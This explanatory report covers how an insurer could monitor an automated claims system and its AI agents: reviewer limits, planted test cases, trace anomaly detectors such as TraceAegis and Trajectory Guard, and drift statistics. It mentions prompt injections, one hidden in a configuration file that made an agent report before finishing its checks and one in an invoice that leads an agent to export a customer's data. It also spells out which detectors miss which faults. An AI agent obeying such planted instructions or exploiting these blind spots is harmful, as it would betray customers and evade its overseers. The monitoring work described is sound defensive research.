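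A ruling at that stage tests whether the allegations are plausible, and no court has decided how long the doctors spent on each claim or how many denials were wrong. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admits that it has used PxDx to determine medical necessity but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let the case cover 3 million people.

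The dispute is largely about the difference between signing off on a decision and reviewing it. Signing shows that a person accepted responsibility for the decision, while a review is an attempt to find out whether it was right, and requires the relevant documents, enough time to read them and the freedom to reach a different answer. "Confirmed by reviewer 14" in the insurer's log could mean either. If the log also recorded which files the reviewer opened and for how long, the insurer could rule out a review in some cases, such as when a plumber's invoice was open for only 1.2 seconds. It couldn't prove that a review took place, because a file can be open without anyone reading it. Constant agreement doesn't prove carelessness either, because even a careful reviewer would rarely disagree when 9,999 decisions in 10,000 are sound.

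### Faults that no single record shows

Even a reviewer who reads every document carefully will pass some faulty decisions, because the fault lies in how the system treats one group of customers compared with another.

Suppose the insurer's policy allows it to refuse a water claim if the customer can't show that the pipes were maintained. Its system decides 20,000 water claims a day, of which 2,000 come from districts where many immigrants live. It refuses 8% of claims from those districts for missing paperwork, but 6% of otherwise similar claims from elsewhere. Those districts therefore get 160 refusals a day instead of the 120 they would get under equal treatment. The 40 extra refusals are discriminatory, but nobody can tell which 40 they are. In all 160 cases the paperwork is missing and the policy permits a refusal, so a reviewer looking at any one of them would have good reason to confirm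 it.

Random sampling wouldn't reveal the pattern either. The reviewers' 2,000 records would include about four water claims from those districts, and on most days none of them would be refusals. To find the pattern, someone has to compare refusal rates across thousands of records, and the log has to contain the district or something else that identifies the group. A difference in refusal rates wouldn't by itself prove a fault, because real claims from different districts may differ in ways that the log doesn't record.

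### What helps reviewers

There is good evidence that breaks counter declining attention. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate also describe a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Breaks that frequent would take up roughly a tenth of the insurer's review capacity. There is less reason to expect breaks to fix the low-prevalence effect, which appears even in experiments too short to produce this decline.

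The evidence on second readers is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which having two people search reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. If two readers each missed 30% of faults independently, together they would miss only 9%. But a second reader is likely to miss a fault that the first missed, as van Terheyden's second refusal suggests.

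Having a second person read each record also halves the number of records that reviewers can cover. In 100 days of random sampling, the insurer's reviewers could read 200,000 records once, which would contain 20 faults, and catch 14 of them. If they instead read 100,000 records twice, they would catch about nine of the 10 faults in them, even on the generous assumption that the two readers miss faults independently. A second reading makes more sense when missing a fault in a record would have serious consequences, or when a detector has ranked the records so well that the next unread record is much less likely to be faulty than the one just read.

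Several other ways of making people search more thoroughly have had disappointing results. Forcing people to wait before they answered did not remove the low-prevalence effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. One experiment removed the effect by having people pick the item most like the target in every image, but this produced a false alarm in every image without a target. When other researchers added a second step, in which people judged whether the item they had picked was really a target, the effect came back. This suggests that screening a log may not by itself make reviewers reliable, because judging an alert is similar to that second step. Paying people may help more than urging them to be thorough, since the title of *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward diminishes the effect.

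There is better evidence for planting known targets among the real cases. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, they mixed in another 50 images that all contained a T, and showed students where it was after each one. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A burst of 50 extra images in the middle, half of which contained a T, worked about as well. In an earlier experiment, such bursts had also improved detection, but with more false alarms.

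The benefit depends on planting the right kind of target. When students searched for both Ts and Os, planted targets helped in proportion to how often they matched the real one. Eye tracking suggested that this was because their eyes went more readily to items that resembled the planted target, although the students inspected no more items than before. At the insurer, planted decimal errors would probably make reviewers better at spotting wrong amounts without helping them notice that the system had misread a policy, and nobody can plant an error they haven't thought of.

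Reviewing planted cases also takes time. If one record in six were planted, as in the experiment, the 20 reviewers would read about 1,670 real records a day instead of 2,000. They would find more real faults overall only if planting cut their misses from 30% to below 16%. The insurer could plant fewer cases, and it would also learn from them how many faults each reviewer misses. Many countries require airports to plant cases using Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners that a weapon was fictitious immediately after they detect it. In the American version, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

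Hiding the model's answer is the most direct response to automation bias, since reviewers can't copy a decision they haven't seen. The search experiments didn't test this, because their participants had no machine's answer to copy. With a scoring system's records, the insurer could easily hide the score and outcome, ask the reviewer for a decision, and have software compare it with the system's. Each case would take longer, though, and some disagreements would be the reviewer's mistakes. If reviewers wrongly disagreed with 5% of sound decisions, a day's 2,000 records would produce about 100 disagreements to resolve, and on most days none of them would be a fault. Hiding the answer is harder with agent traces. A reviewer can decide a burst pipe claim without seeing the agent's explanation, but can't check whether the agent exceeded its permissions without seeing what it did.

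## Scoring single records and sequences of actions

The insurer's reviewers can check only 2,000 records a day, so the choice of records matters a great deal. Automated detectors make that choice by comparing each record with a baseline. The simplest methods use a baseline written by a person, and more complex ones learn it from past records.

### Rules and permitted processes

A fixed rule treats as normal whatever its author allows. The insurer might have three:

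- A payment must not exceed the amount claimed.
- An agent must not pay more than €2,000.
- A car repair above €500 needs photos.

The first rule catches the €48,000 payment on a €480 claim. Rules take little computing power to run on a million records, and a reviewer who gets an alert knows which rule the system broke. But rules cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. The 300 car repairs priced between €480 and €499 all comply with the photo rule, and whoever submitted them may have chosen the prices for that reason. The problem is worse with agents because they can do so many different things. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) argues that writing comprehensive rules for agents takes a lot of manual work and still leaves gaps.

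Conformance checking applies the same idea to the order of events. Someone draws up a model of the permitted process, and software compares each trace with it. For small claims, the model might be: open the policy, fetch the invoice, pay or refuse, message the customer. A common way to measure the fit is to count the fewest steps that the software would have to remove or insert to turn the trace into a permitted one:

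fitness = 1 − changes needed ÷ (steps in the trace + steps in the shortest permitted path)

Suppose an agent opens the policy, pays and messages the customer without fetching the invoice. One insertion repairs the trace, so its fitness is 1 − 1/(3 + 4), or 0.86. If the agent pays first and then does everything else in order, the software removes the payment from the start and inserts it in its proper place, so the fitness is 1 − 2/(4 + 4), or 0.75. The comparison also shows the reviewer which step is misplaced.

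This works well when there are few legitimate ways to do a job. An agent that takes sixty steps may have thousands of legitimate paths, so a strict model produces false alarms and a loose one permits almost anything. A trace can also follow the permitted process and still end in the wrong decision, as happened with the refused €900 water claim.

### Isolation forest

Isolation forest, a method from 2008, needs neither rules nor examples of faults. It treats most of the log as normal and measures how many random splits of the data it takes to separate a record from the rest. Unusual records take fewer splits.

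Suppose the insurer has five windscreen claims, for €200, €220, €250, €300 and €1,200. The algorithm goes like this:

1. Pick a field at random. Here the only field is the amount.
2. Pick a random value between the smallest and largest amounts, and split the claims into two groups there.
3. Keep splitting each group in the same way until every claim is alone.
4. Count the splits it took to isolate each claim. For a claim x, this is h(x).
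5. Start again with new random choices, do this many times, and average the counts to get E[h(x)].

The amounts span €1,000, and €900 of that lies between the €300 and €1,200 claims, so the first split isolates the €1,200 claim 90% of the time.

A record in a larger set naturally takes more splits to isolate, so the score divides by c(n), the average number to expect for n records:

s = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

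c(n) = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

For five claims, c(5) is 2 × 2.083 − 1.6, or 2.57.

| Claim | Average splits, E[h(x)] | Score, s |
|---|---|---|
| €220 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| €1,200 | 1.10 | 0.74 |

A record that takes exactly the average number of splits scores 0.5, and the score gets closer to 1 the fewer splits it takes.

Each round uses a small random sample of the log, often 256 records, and about a hundred rounds are usually enough, so the method is fast. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports less than a millisecond per agent trace on an ordinary processor.

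The weaknesses come from the random cuts. If a claim has 30 fields and is odd in only one of them, most cuts fall on fields where it looks ordinary, which lowers its score. Odd combinations are even harder to detect. A €9,000 storm claim in a month of still weather is unusual only as a combination, so the cuts have to separate it on both fields. Records of a frequent fault also cluster together, so each of a thousand identical wrong refusals would get a low score.

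### Predicting the next event

Isolation forest treats a record as a row of fields and ignores the order of events, unless someone turns that order into a field. DeepLog (Du et al., 2017) learns the order of events from the log. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) describes how DeepLog works.

Software first reduces each log message to a template by removing the parts that vary. "Paid €990" and "Paid €220" would both become "Paid *". A neural network then learns to predict the next template from the ones before it, using only normal sequences. DeepLog's network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier items. After training, DeepLog flags any event whose template isn't among the network's top predictions.

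For example, suppose the insurer's agent has opened a policy and fetched an invoice. The network might assign a 72% chance to a payment coming next, 15% to a request for another document, 11% to a refusal and 2% to anything else. If the insurer accepts the top three predictions, any other event raises an alert. The baseline is therefore whatever usually came next in the training sequences.

DeepLog reached an F1 of 0.96 on HDFS, a public dataset. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A perfect detector scores 1, and the insurer's detector, with 3% precision and 60% recall, scores 0.06. HDFS comes from software that stores files in blocks across more than 200 computers. It contains 11 million messages in 575,061 sessions, one for each block, and 2.9% of the sessions are labeled anomalous.

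### What the benchmarks measured

Deep learning models had achieved high scores, such as 0.96, but Le and Zhang retested DeepLog and four later models and found that the results depended heavily on how researchers divided the data. Some had shuffled the log before splitting it into training and test parts. A model could then learn from events that came after the ones it was tested on, which is impossible for a detector in live use.

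The effect was large on BGL, a log of 4.7 million messages from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer. DeepLog's F1 was 0.927 with shuffled data, but 0.426 when Le and Zhang trained it on the first 80% of the log and tested it on the rest. In the second test it caught more of the anomalies (99% instead of 90%), but its precision fell from 95% to 27%, and it flagged 56% of the normal stretches of log. DeepLog treats every new type of event as an anomaly, and the supercomputer kept producing new types. An insurer that often gives its agents new tools would have the same problem.

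A model called LogRobust performed much better, with an F1 of 0.967 on data in time order. It uses the wording of messages, so it can match a new message to similar old ones. However, it learns from labelled anomalies, and the insurer has few of those.

Rarer anomalies are also harder to detect. Le and Zhang varied the share of anomalies in the HDFS dataset, and DeepLog's F1 fell from 0.978 at 15% to 0.640 at 0.1%. The insurer's faults are ten times rarer than 0.1%.

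The datasets may also be too easy. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) examined six of them in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* and found that most of the anomalies have little to do with the order of events, and that simple techniques detect them well. One method in the review's code repository, *anomaly detection log datasets*, counts how often each type of event occurs in an HDFS session and compares the counts with those of normal sessions. Its best F1 is 0.958, about the same as DeepLog's. On BGL, a method that flags any type of event absent from a small sample of normal events reaches 0.993. That sample came from the whole period of the log, though, so the method might do much worse if the sample came only from the earlier part.

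*Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) shows why HDFS is so easy. Its 575,061 sessions contain only 589 different combinations of event counts. After a random split, 99.95% of the test sessions have the same counts as a training session, so a detector mostly has to recognise repeats.

The researchers then kept all sessions with the same counts on the same side of the split. They measured average precision, which shows how well a detector ranks anomalies above normal sessions (1 is perfect). An LSTM's score fell from 0.999 to 0.627, while the score of a basic statistical model that used only the counts fell from 0.991 to 0.867. Scores varied a lot across five random groupings, so the exact gap is uncertain.

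Simple counts don't always perform best. When Xiao and colleagues tested the same methods on BGL in time order, a model that used the words in the messages scored highest, at 0.676. The best count model scored 0.448 and the LSTM scored 0.236. Nearly half of the message templates in the log first appeared in the test period, so being able to interpret unfamiliar messages probably helped.

This may be part of the appeal of language models. In *LLM4Log*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) found 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply these models to software logs. But the older results are a good reason for the insurer to test any complicated detector against a simple count before paying for it, using records from after the training period.

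### Reducing an agent's run to numbers

Server software such as HDFS tends to repeat the same steps, but an agent may take different steps each time it gets the same request. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) still tried conventional methods on agent traces in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. A silent failure is a run that goes wrong without producing a clear error signal.

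The researchers used two multi-agent systems. One uses three agents and nine tools to answer questions about the stock market, and the other uses nine agents and six tools for research and writing. They ran the systems on hundreds of requests, with different language models and both clear and vague standing instructions. The failures arose during these runs rather than being planted.

Pathak and colleagues reduced each trace to 16 features, such as the number of steps, the number of different tools, the time taken and the amount of text processed. They labelled a trace anomalous if it departed from the path an expert had set for the request, called any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. Well over half the traces were anomalous by this definition, so a detector's accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of flagging every trace.

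| Method | What it learns from | Accuracy, stock market | Accuracy, research and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Labelled normal and anomalous traces | 98% | 95% |
| SVDD | Normal traces | 96% | 90% |
| Isolation forest | Normal traces | 89% | 89% |
| K-means | Unlabelled traces | 85% | 83% |
| Flagging every trace | Nothing | 62% | 64% |

XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. SVDD draws a tight boundary around the normal traces and flags any trace outside it. K-means sorts traces into groups and treats small or sparse groups as anomalous. SVDD's result is the most encouraging for the insurer, which has plenty of normal traces and few labelled faults.

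The test was easier than it sounds, however. A trace that called a tool twice was anomalous by definition, and the features that mattered most were counts of steps, tools and agents. Two fixed rules, one for repeated calls and one for recorded errors, would have caught all of those cases without any machine learning. The rule against repeated calls is also too strict for many real jobs. For example, a claims agent may have good reason to call the same tool twice to fetch two invoices.

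Detectors can still miss runs whose only fault is a wrong path. In the stock-market test, XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies, and SVDD missed the same 13 plus three more. Pathak and colleagues found that some anomalous runs were short and contained no repetition or error, so their features looked normal.

The researchers also list answers with missing details as a type of silent failure, but they didn't label these answers. They may be the hardest failures to find from features like step counts because, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out, an omission barely changes the structure of a run. If the insurer's agent pays for a burst pipe but leaves out the ruined floor, the trace still has the usual steps and tools and a plausible amount.

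### Learning the order and conditions of tool calls

TraceAegis is close to conformance checking, except that software works out the permitted process from past traces. It needs only the tool calls, their inputs and results, and their order, not the agent's instructions or reasoning, so a gateway between the agent and its tools can record all the data it needs.

One of the agents in the test directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up keywords for the symptoms, uses a recommendation tool to find suitable departments and fetches a checklist from each. TraceAegis first sorts the tools into levels by where they appear in normal traces. The keyword tool is on the first level, the recommendation tool on the second and the departments on the third. Tools on the same level can come in any order, since it doesn't matter whether the agent contacts orthopaedics or psychiatry first. TraceAegis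 then divides each trace into short units, such as "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics".

Next, a language model summarises the conditions under which each kind of unit occurred. If past patients with knee pain and arm pain went to orthopaedics, both symptoms become conditions for that unit. A new trace gets two checks:

- If it contains a unit that never occurred in the past traces, TraceAegis flags it.
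- If all its units are familiar, a language model compares the conditions. Sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry would raise an alert here.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the hospital agent and on one that handles purchasing requests. For each agent, they had 1,300 normal traces and 300 artificial abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had unfamiliar sequences, which the researchers produced with improper requests or malicious replies from tools. The other half had familiar sequences with a wrong match, such as a service request sent to the equipment department.

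The baselines were five language models working without TraceAegis. Adding TraceAegis raised F1 in all ten comparisons. For the hospital agent, the best F1 was 0.965 with DeepSeek-V3, which scored 0.850 alone. For purchasing, the best was 0.936 with GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.648 alone. In the purchasing tests, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every language model, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 wrong matches, depending on the model.

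The published figures imply that half the test traces were abnormal and that, in the best hospital result, TraceAegis flagged about 10 of 300 normal ones, a false-positive rate of 3.3%. SVDD's rate on the stock-market traces works out to about the same. At that rate, either detector would produce about 33,000 false alerts a day on the insurer's log.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company during an exercise in which staff attacked one of the company's own agents. In one attack, instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences. The agent was in real use, but these attacks were artificial too, and Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the exercise.

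Later traces can add to TraceAegis's model of normal behavior but can't remove anything from it, which is a weakness when the monitored system changes. If someone includes a faulty trace among the normal ones by mistake, the same sequence will pass the first check from then on. TraceAegis also flags every legitimate new sequence until someone adds it.

### A small sequence model

Trajectory Guard uses a small neural network to judge whether an agent's steps suit the request and whether they make sense in that order. One part of the network converts the request into 128 numbers. The other part processes the steps one after another, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the steps from those numbers.

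Training reduces a combined measure of error:

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

The contrastive term is small when the numbers for a request are close to those for its own trace and far from those for other traces. The reconstruction term is small when the network rebuilds the steps accurately, which it does best for the kinds of sequence it was trained on. A trace therefore counts as normal when its sequence of steps is familiar and fits the request. In a validation test, the two terms together reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the contrastive term alone and 0.75 for the reconstruction term alone.

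Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal traces from two public datasets. GPT-5, a language model, created the main test anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into good traces. In one example, an agent meant to arrange a customer's phone contracts also searches for new apps to download. On 1,000 normal and 836 altered traces, Trajectory Guard reached an F1 of 0.88 for one dataset and 0.94 for the other.

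The detector took 32 milliseconds per trace on a graphics processor, so one processor could check a million traces in about nine hours. Language models judging the same traces through an online service took 557 to 735 milliseconds per trace. The best language model was slightly more accurate, with an overall F1 of 0.95 compared with the detector's 0.92.

Isolation forest scored an F1 of only 0.53 in this test. Only 43% of its alerts were anomalies, although anomalies made up 46% of the test traces, so picking traces at random would have worked as well. Advani attributes this to the features, which were the average of the embeddings of all the steps in a trace. One bad step among ten good ones hardly changes that average. The same algorithm reached 89% accuracy on Pathak and colleagues' counts. The two tests used different traces and different anomalies, but the results suggest that the choice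 of features can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

Wrong steps as defined by GPT-5 may differ from the mistakes that agents really make. Advani acknowledges this risk, so the test also included two outside collections: 3,802 traces from a security benchmark and 184 logs of failures in multi-agent systems. Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of the first and 92% of the second. But neither collection had any normal traces, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

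Trajectory Guard's F1 fell from 0.96 on traces of two to five steps to 0.87 on traces of eleven or more, because the network has to fit every trace into 128 numbers, whatever its length. It would presumably do worse still on the insurer's sixty-step runs.

### One trace, three methods

Suppose a customer claims €220 for a chipped windscreen, and the agent takes seven steps. The insurer runs three detectors on the trace: its fixed rules, an isolation forest and a next-event model like DeepLog. The probabilities in the table are invented.

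| Step | Agent's action | Next-event model's probability | Among its top three predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the policy | 94% | Yes |
| 2 | Fetch the invoice | 88% | Yes |
| 3 | Open the customer's file | 12% | Yes |
| 4 | Export the customer's file | 0.1% | No |
| 5 | Change the customer's email address | 0.3% | No |
| 6 | Pay €220 | 61% | Yes |
| 7 | Message the customer | 90% | Yes |

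The rules don't flag anything. The payment matches the claim and is below €2,000, and a windscreen claim doesn't count as a car repair above €500. The agent also has permission for every action, since customers sometimes ask for a copy of their data or change their email address.

The isolation forest uses features of the whole run: seven steps, seven tools, 46 seconds, no errors and a payment of €220. All of these are ordinary. With samples of 256 traces, c(n) is about 10.2. If the trace takes 10.9 splits on average, its score is 2^(−10.9/10.2), or 0.48. The insurer's threshold is 0.6, so there is no alert.

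Only the next-event model flags the trace, at steps 4 and 5. A reviewer who gets the alert still has to find out whether anything is wrong. If the customer asked for the export and the new address in the same message as the claim, the agent did what it was asked to do. If not, someone may have hidden an instruction in the invoice to take over the account. The next-event model can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the customer's request. Trajectory Guard might be able to, because it compares the steps with the request.

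With other traces, a different detector would raise the alert, or none would:

| Trace | Rules | Isolation forest | Next-event model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export and new email address during a windscreen claim | No alert | No alert | **Alert** |
| Usual steps, but a payment of €2,600 | **Alert** | No alert | No alert |
| Agent fetches the same photo 60 times | No alert | **Alert** | No alert |
| Usual steps, then a wrong refusal of a €900 water claim | No alert | No alert | No alert |

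The next-event model misses the €2,600 payment because the template leaves out the amount, and the isolation forest misses it because many of the insurer's claims are that large. The next-event model also misses the repeated photo because agents often fetch several photos in a row, so another photo is always among the most likely next steps. The isolation forest detects it because a run of more than 60 steps is rare for this agent.

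The insurer could run all three detectors, since each finds something the others miss, but they would share the same 2,000 reviews a day. It can save some of those reviews by turning what reviewers learn into rules. Once a reviewer confirms that the export was an attack, an engineer can write a rule that holds any payment when an agent exports a file and changes the email address during the same claim.

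None of the three would flag the 300 car repairs just under €500. To find them, the insurer would have to compare that garage's claims, as a group, with those of other garages.

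## Comparing groups of records

Comparing garages makes the 300 car repairs easy to find. Suppose 4% of repairs at the insurer's other garages cost between €480 and €499. A garage with 300 repairs would normally have about 12 in that range, but all 300 of this garage's repairs fall within it.

Similar comparisons can reveal faults in the AI system itself. The insurer can compare this week's decisions with last month's, one group of customers with another, a new version of the claims model with the old one, or an agent's actions on one task with its actions on another. Someone has to choose what to count and which groups to compare, and either choice can hide a fault.

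### Small rises that last

Suppose the insurer's system normally denies 20% of claims. The daily rate varies with weather and holidays, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The simplest alarm goes off on any day when the rate is more than three standard deviations above normal, or above 21.5%. That would catch a sudden jump. But if a new version of the claims model raised the rate by only half a point, the system would deny 5,000 more claims a day, and the alarm would take an average of 44 days to go off.

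A CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum") adds up small excesses, so several slightly high days can together raise an alarm that none of them would raise alone. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. Each day, the software calculates a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is today's denial rate, μ is the normal rate and S_(t−1) is yesterday's total. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up. The total can't fall below zero, so a run of low days doesn't offset a later rise. The method raises an alarm when today's total, S_t, goes above a limit, h.

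A common choice for k is half the rise that the user wants to detect, which here is 0.25 points. The insurer sets h at five standard deviations, or 2.5 points. The new version starts work on day 3:

| Day | Denial rate, x_t | x_t − μ − k | Running total, S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 19.7% | −0.55 | 0 |
| 3 | 20.6% | +0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 20.9% | +0.65 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 20.3% | +0.05 | 1.05 |
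| 6 | 20.8% | +0.55 | 1.60 |
| 7 | 20.7% | +0.45 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 20.4% | +0.15 | 2.20 |
| 9 | 20.8% | +0.55 | **2.75** |

The alarm goes off on day 9, although the rate has never come near 21.5%. By then the system has denied about 45,000 more claims than it normally would.

Users can choose h and k by their effect on the average run length, which is the average number of samples before an alarm. According to the documentation for the statistics software SAS, this average should be long while nothing has changed and short after a shift. If the daily rates are independent and follow a normal curve, the insurer's settings give a false alarm about once in 930 days and detect a half-point rise in about 10 days. The simple alarm gives a false alarm about once in 740 days and takes longer to detect the same rise.

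JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* also recommends the method for gradual drift, but the method works only if μ stays fixed. If the insurer recalculated μ every month from the latest decisions, a slow rise would become part of the baseline. A fault present from the first day would also become part of the baseline. The formula detects only rises, so the insurer needs a second running total to detect falls in the denial rate, which could mean the system is paying claims it should refuse.

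### When 100,000 extra denials look minor

Banks have a similar problem with credit scoring. A bank may have to wait a year to learn whether its model predicted defaults correctly, so in the meantime it checks whether its current customers still resemble the ones it used to build the model. According to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, the most widely used measure for this is the population stability index:

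PSI = sum of (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i ÷ e_i) over all categories

Here e_i is the expected share of records in category i, and a_i is the actual share. The index is zero when nothing has changed. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. Some users replace the 0.25 cutoff with 0.2, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures of data quality in medical AI, also uses 0.2.

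Suppose the insurer's denial rate jumps from 20% to 30%. There are two categories, denied and approved, so the index is

(0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2) + (0.7 − 0.8) × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8) = 0.041 + 0.013 = 0.054

The index is well below the first warning level, even though the system is denying 100,000 more claims a day. The denial rate would have to reach about 34% for the index to pass 0.1, and about 43% for it to pass 0.25.

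A test of proportions catches the jump at once. It compares the change with the standard error, which measures how much a rate would vary by chance alone:

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points

The rise of 10 points is therefore 250 standard errors, when even three would be rare by chance.

The two methods disagree because the index ignores the number of records. If the insurer had decided only 50 claims and denied 15 instead of the expected 10, the index would also be 0.054, although chance would produce at least that many denials about one time in 16. With a million claims, the index would rarely exceed 0.000004 by chance. The 0.1 level is a rule of thumb that ignores this difference, and du Pisanie and colleagues describe earlier papers that criticise the index for that reason. The index is also unusable when a category is empty in only one group, because the formula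 then gives infinity.

But the test of proportions flags very small differences when groups are large. With a million claims, three standard errors are 0.12 percentage points, so a rise in the denial rate from 20% to 20.2% would raise an alarm. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 customers, half of them men. If the share of men in a later sample of the same size is 50.5%, a standard test gives a 0.15% probability that chance alone would produce a difference that large. They think most practitioners would ignore a change that small.

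The test also assumes that claims are independent, but one storm can produce thousands of similar claims. The insurer's denial rate normally varies by 0.5 points from day to day, over 12 times what the test allows for. An alarm set at three standard errors in either direction would go off on about four out of five ordinary days. The insurer should instead measure the variation in its own past decisions, as in the CUSUM example.

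As one alternative, du Pisanie and colleagues propose an effect size, which doesn't depend on the number of records. With two categories, it is the change in the rate divided by √(e × (1 − e)), where e is the expected rate. The jump to 30% gives 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, well above their suggested warning level of 0.1, while a rise to 20.2% gives only 0.005. The effect size handles both cases better than either of the other methods. However, a rise to 23.9% would stay below the warning level, even though it means 39,000 extra denials a day.

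The insurer can't use a general-purpose threshold to decide how many extra denials are acceptable. Another measure in the review is the largest relative change in any category, which is 50% for the jump to 30%. The user chooses the warning level, which should be lower the more serious a mistake would be. At the insurer, a 5% level would trigger an alarm once the system denied 10,000 more claims than usual in a day.

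### Shifts that cancel out and shifts in the mix

An overall rate can stay the same while the system gets much worse for some customers. Suppose half the insurer's claims are for homes and half for cars, and a new version of the model treats them differently:

| | Claims a day | Denied before | Denied after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 500,000 | 100,000 (20%) | 150,000 (30%) | +50,000 |
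| Car | 500,000 | 100,000 (20%) | 50,000 (10%) | −50,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 200,000 (20%) | 200,000 (20%) | 0 |

Neither a CUSUM chart of the overall rate nor any of the other measures would show anything. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn banks about the same problem. If a change in one attribute lowers applicants' estimated risk and a change in another raises it, the average risk may stay level, and an analyst who looks only at the average will conclude that nothing has changed.

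An overall rate can also change because the inputs have drifted, even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose the insurer normally denies 30% of home claims and 15% of car claims, and a third of its claims are for homes, so its overall denial rate is 20%. After a gale, half the claims are for homes, and the overall rate rises to 22.5%, five standard deviations above normal. The insurer can avoid this false alarm by tracking each type of claim separately, or by calculating what the overall rate would have been with the usual mix of claims.

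The insurer can better compare two versions of a model by running the same claims through both, because any difference in the denial rate must then come from the model. This is harder with agents, because a second run must not pay the customer twice. The insurer would need to use simulated tools for the second run, and the agent might behave differently with them.

### The cost of checking many groups

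Checking subgroups would also reveal the discrimination against districts where many immigrants live. The system refuses 8% of the 2,000 water claims a day from those districts and 6% of the other 18,000. In one day's claims, the difference is about 3.5 standard errors. That looks convincing if the insurer had planned to make only that comparison, but less so if it was the most suspicious result out of thousands.

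If nothing is wrong, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. With m independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

With 20 groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is already 64%. If the insurer divided its claims by 20 types, 50 districts and three sales channels, it would have 3,000 groups and get about 150 false alarms a day. Raising the limit to three standard errors would reduce that to about eight.

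The Bonferroni correction is a simple way to limit false alarms. It divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 3,000 groups, the chance for each is 0.05 ÷ 3,000, which corresponds to a limit of about 4.3 standard errors. The gap in water claims wouldn't reach that limit after one day, but it would be about 5 standard errors with two days' claims. Waiting the extra day seems reasonable, since the correction avoids thousands of false alarms a month.

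Shifts are harder to detect in small groups. An average group would have about 333 claims a day and would raise an alarm only if its denial rate rose from 20% to over 29% in one day. The insurer could combine several days or use fewer groups, but with broader groups it might again miss shifts that cancel out. It should probably choose a few important comparisons in advance, such as those involving legally protected groups, and apply the stricter limit to the rest.

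### Hodoscope's map of agent actions

Denial rates suit a scoring system because every record has one of a few outcomes. An agent can do so many things that nobody may know what to count. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool of that name for this situation, which they published in April 2026. It groups similar actions without a list of known faults, and then looks for kinds of action that are more common in one group of traces than in the others. It works as follows:

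1. Software splits each trace into single actions, each consisting of a tool call and its result.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines: what the agent did, and its apparent reason. The summary leaves out the names of files and programs. For example, a command that displays lines 360 to 380 of one particular file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic".
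3. An embedding model converts each summary into 3,072 numbers.
4. A method called t-SNE turns these numbers into positions on a flat map, with similar summaries close together. The software repeats actions from smaller groups for this step, so that the largest group doesn't determine the layout.
5. At each point on the map, the software estimates how densely each group's actions are packed, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
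6. The software ranks each group's actions for review, favouring those in areas where that group is unusually dense.

If f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p, and there are K groups, the difference in step 5 is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (sum of the other groups' densities at p) ÷ (K − 1)

Suppose the insurer compares three versions of its claims agent. In the area of the map for exporting a customer's file, the newest version has a density of 0.08, and the older two have 0.01 and 0.03. The older two average 0.02, so the difference is 0.08 − 0.02, or 0.06. If this is the largest difference for the newest version, an export comes first in that version's ranking.

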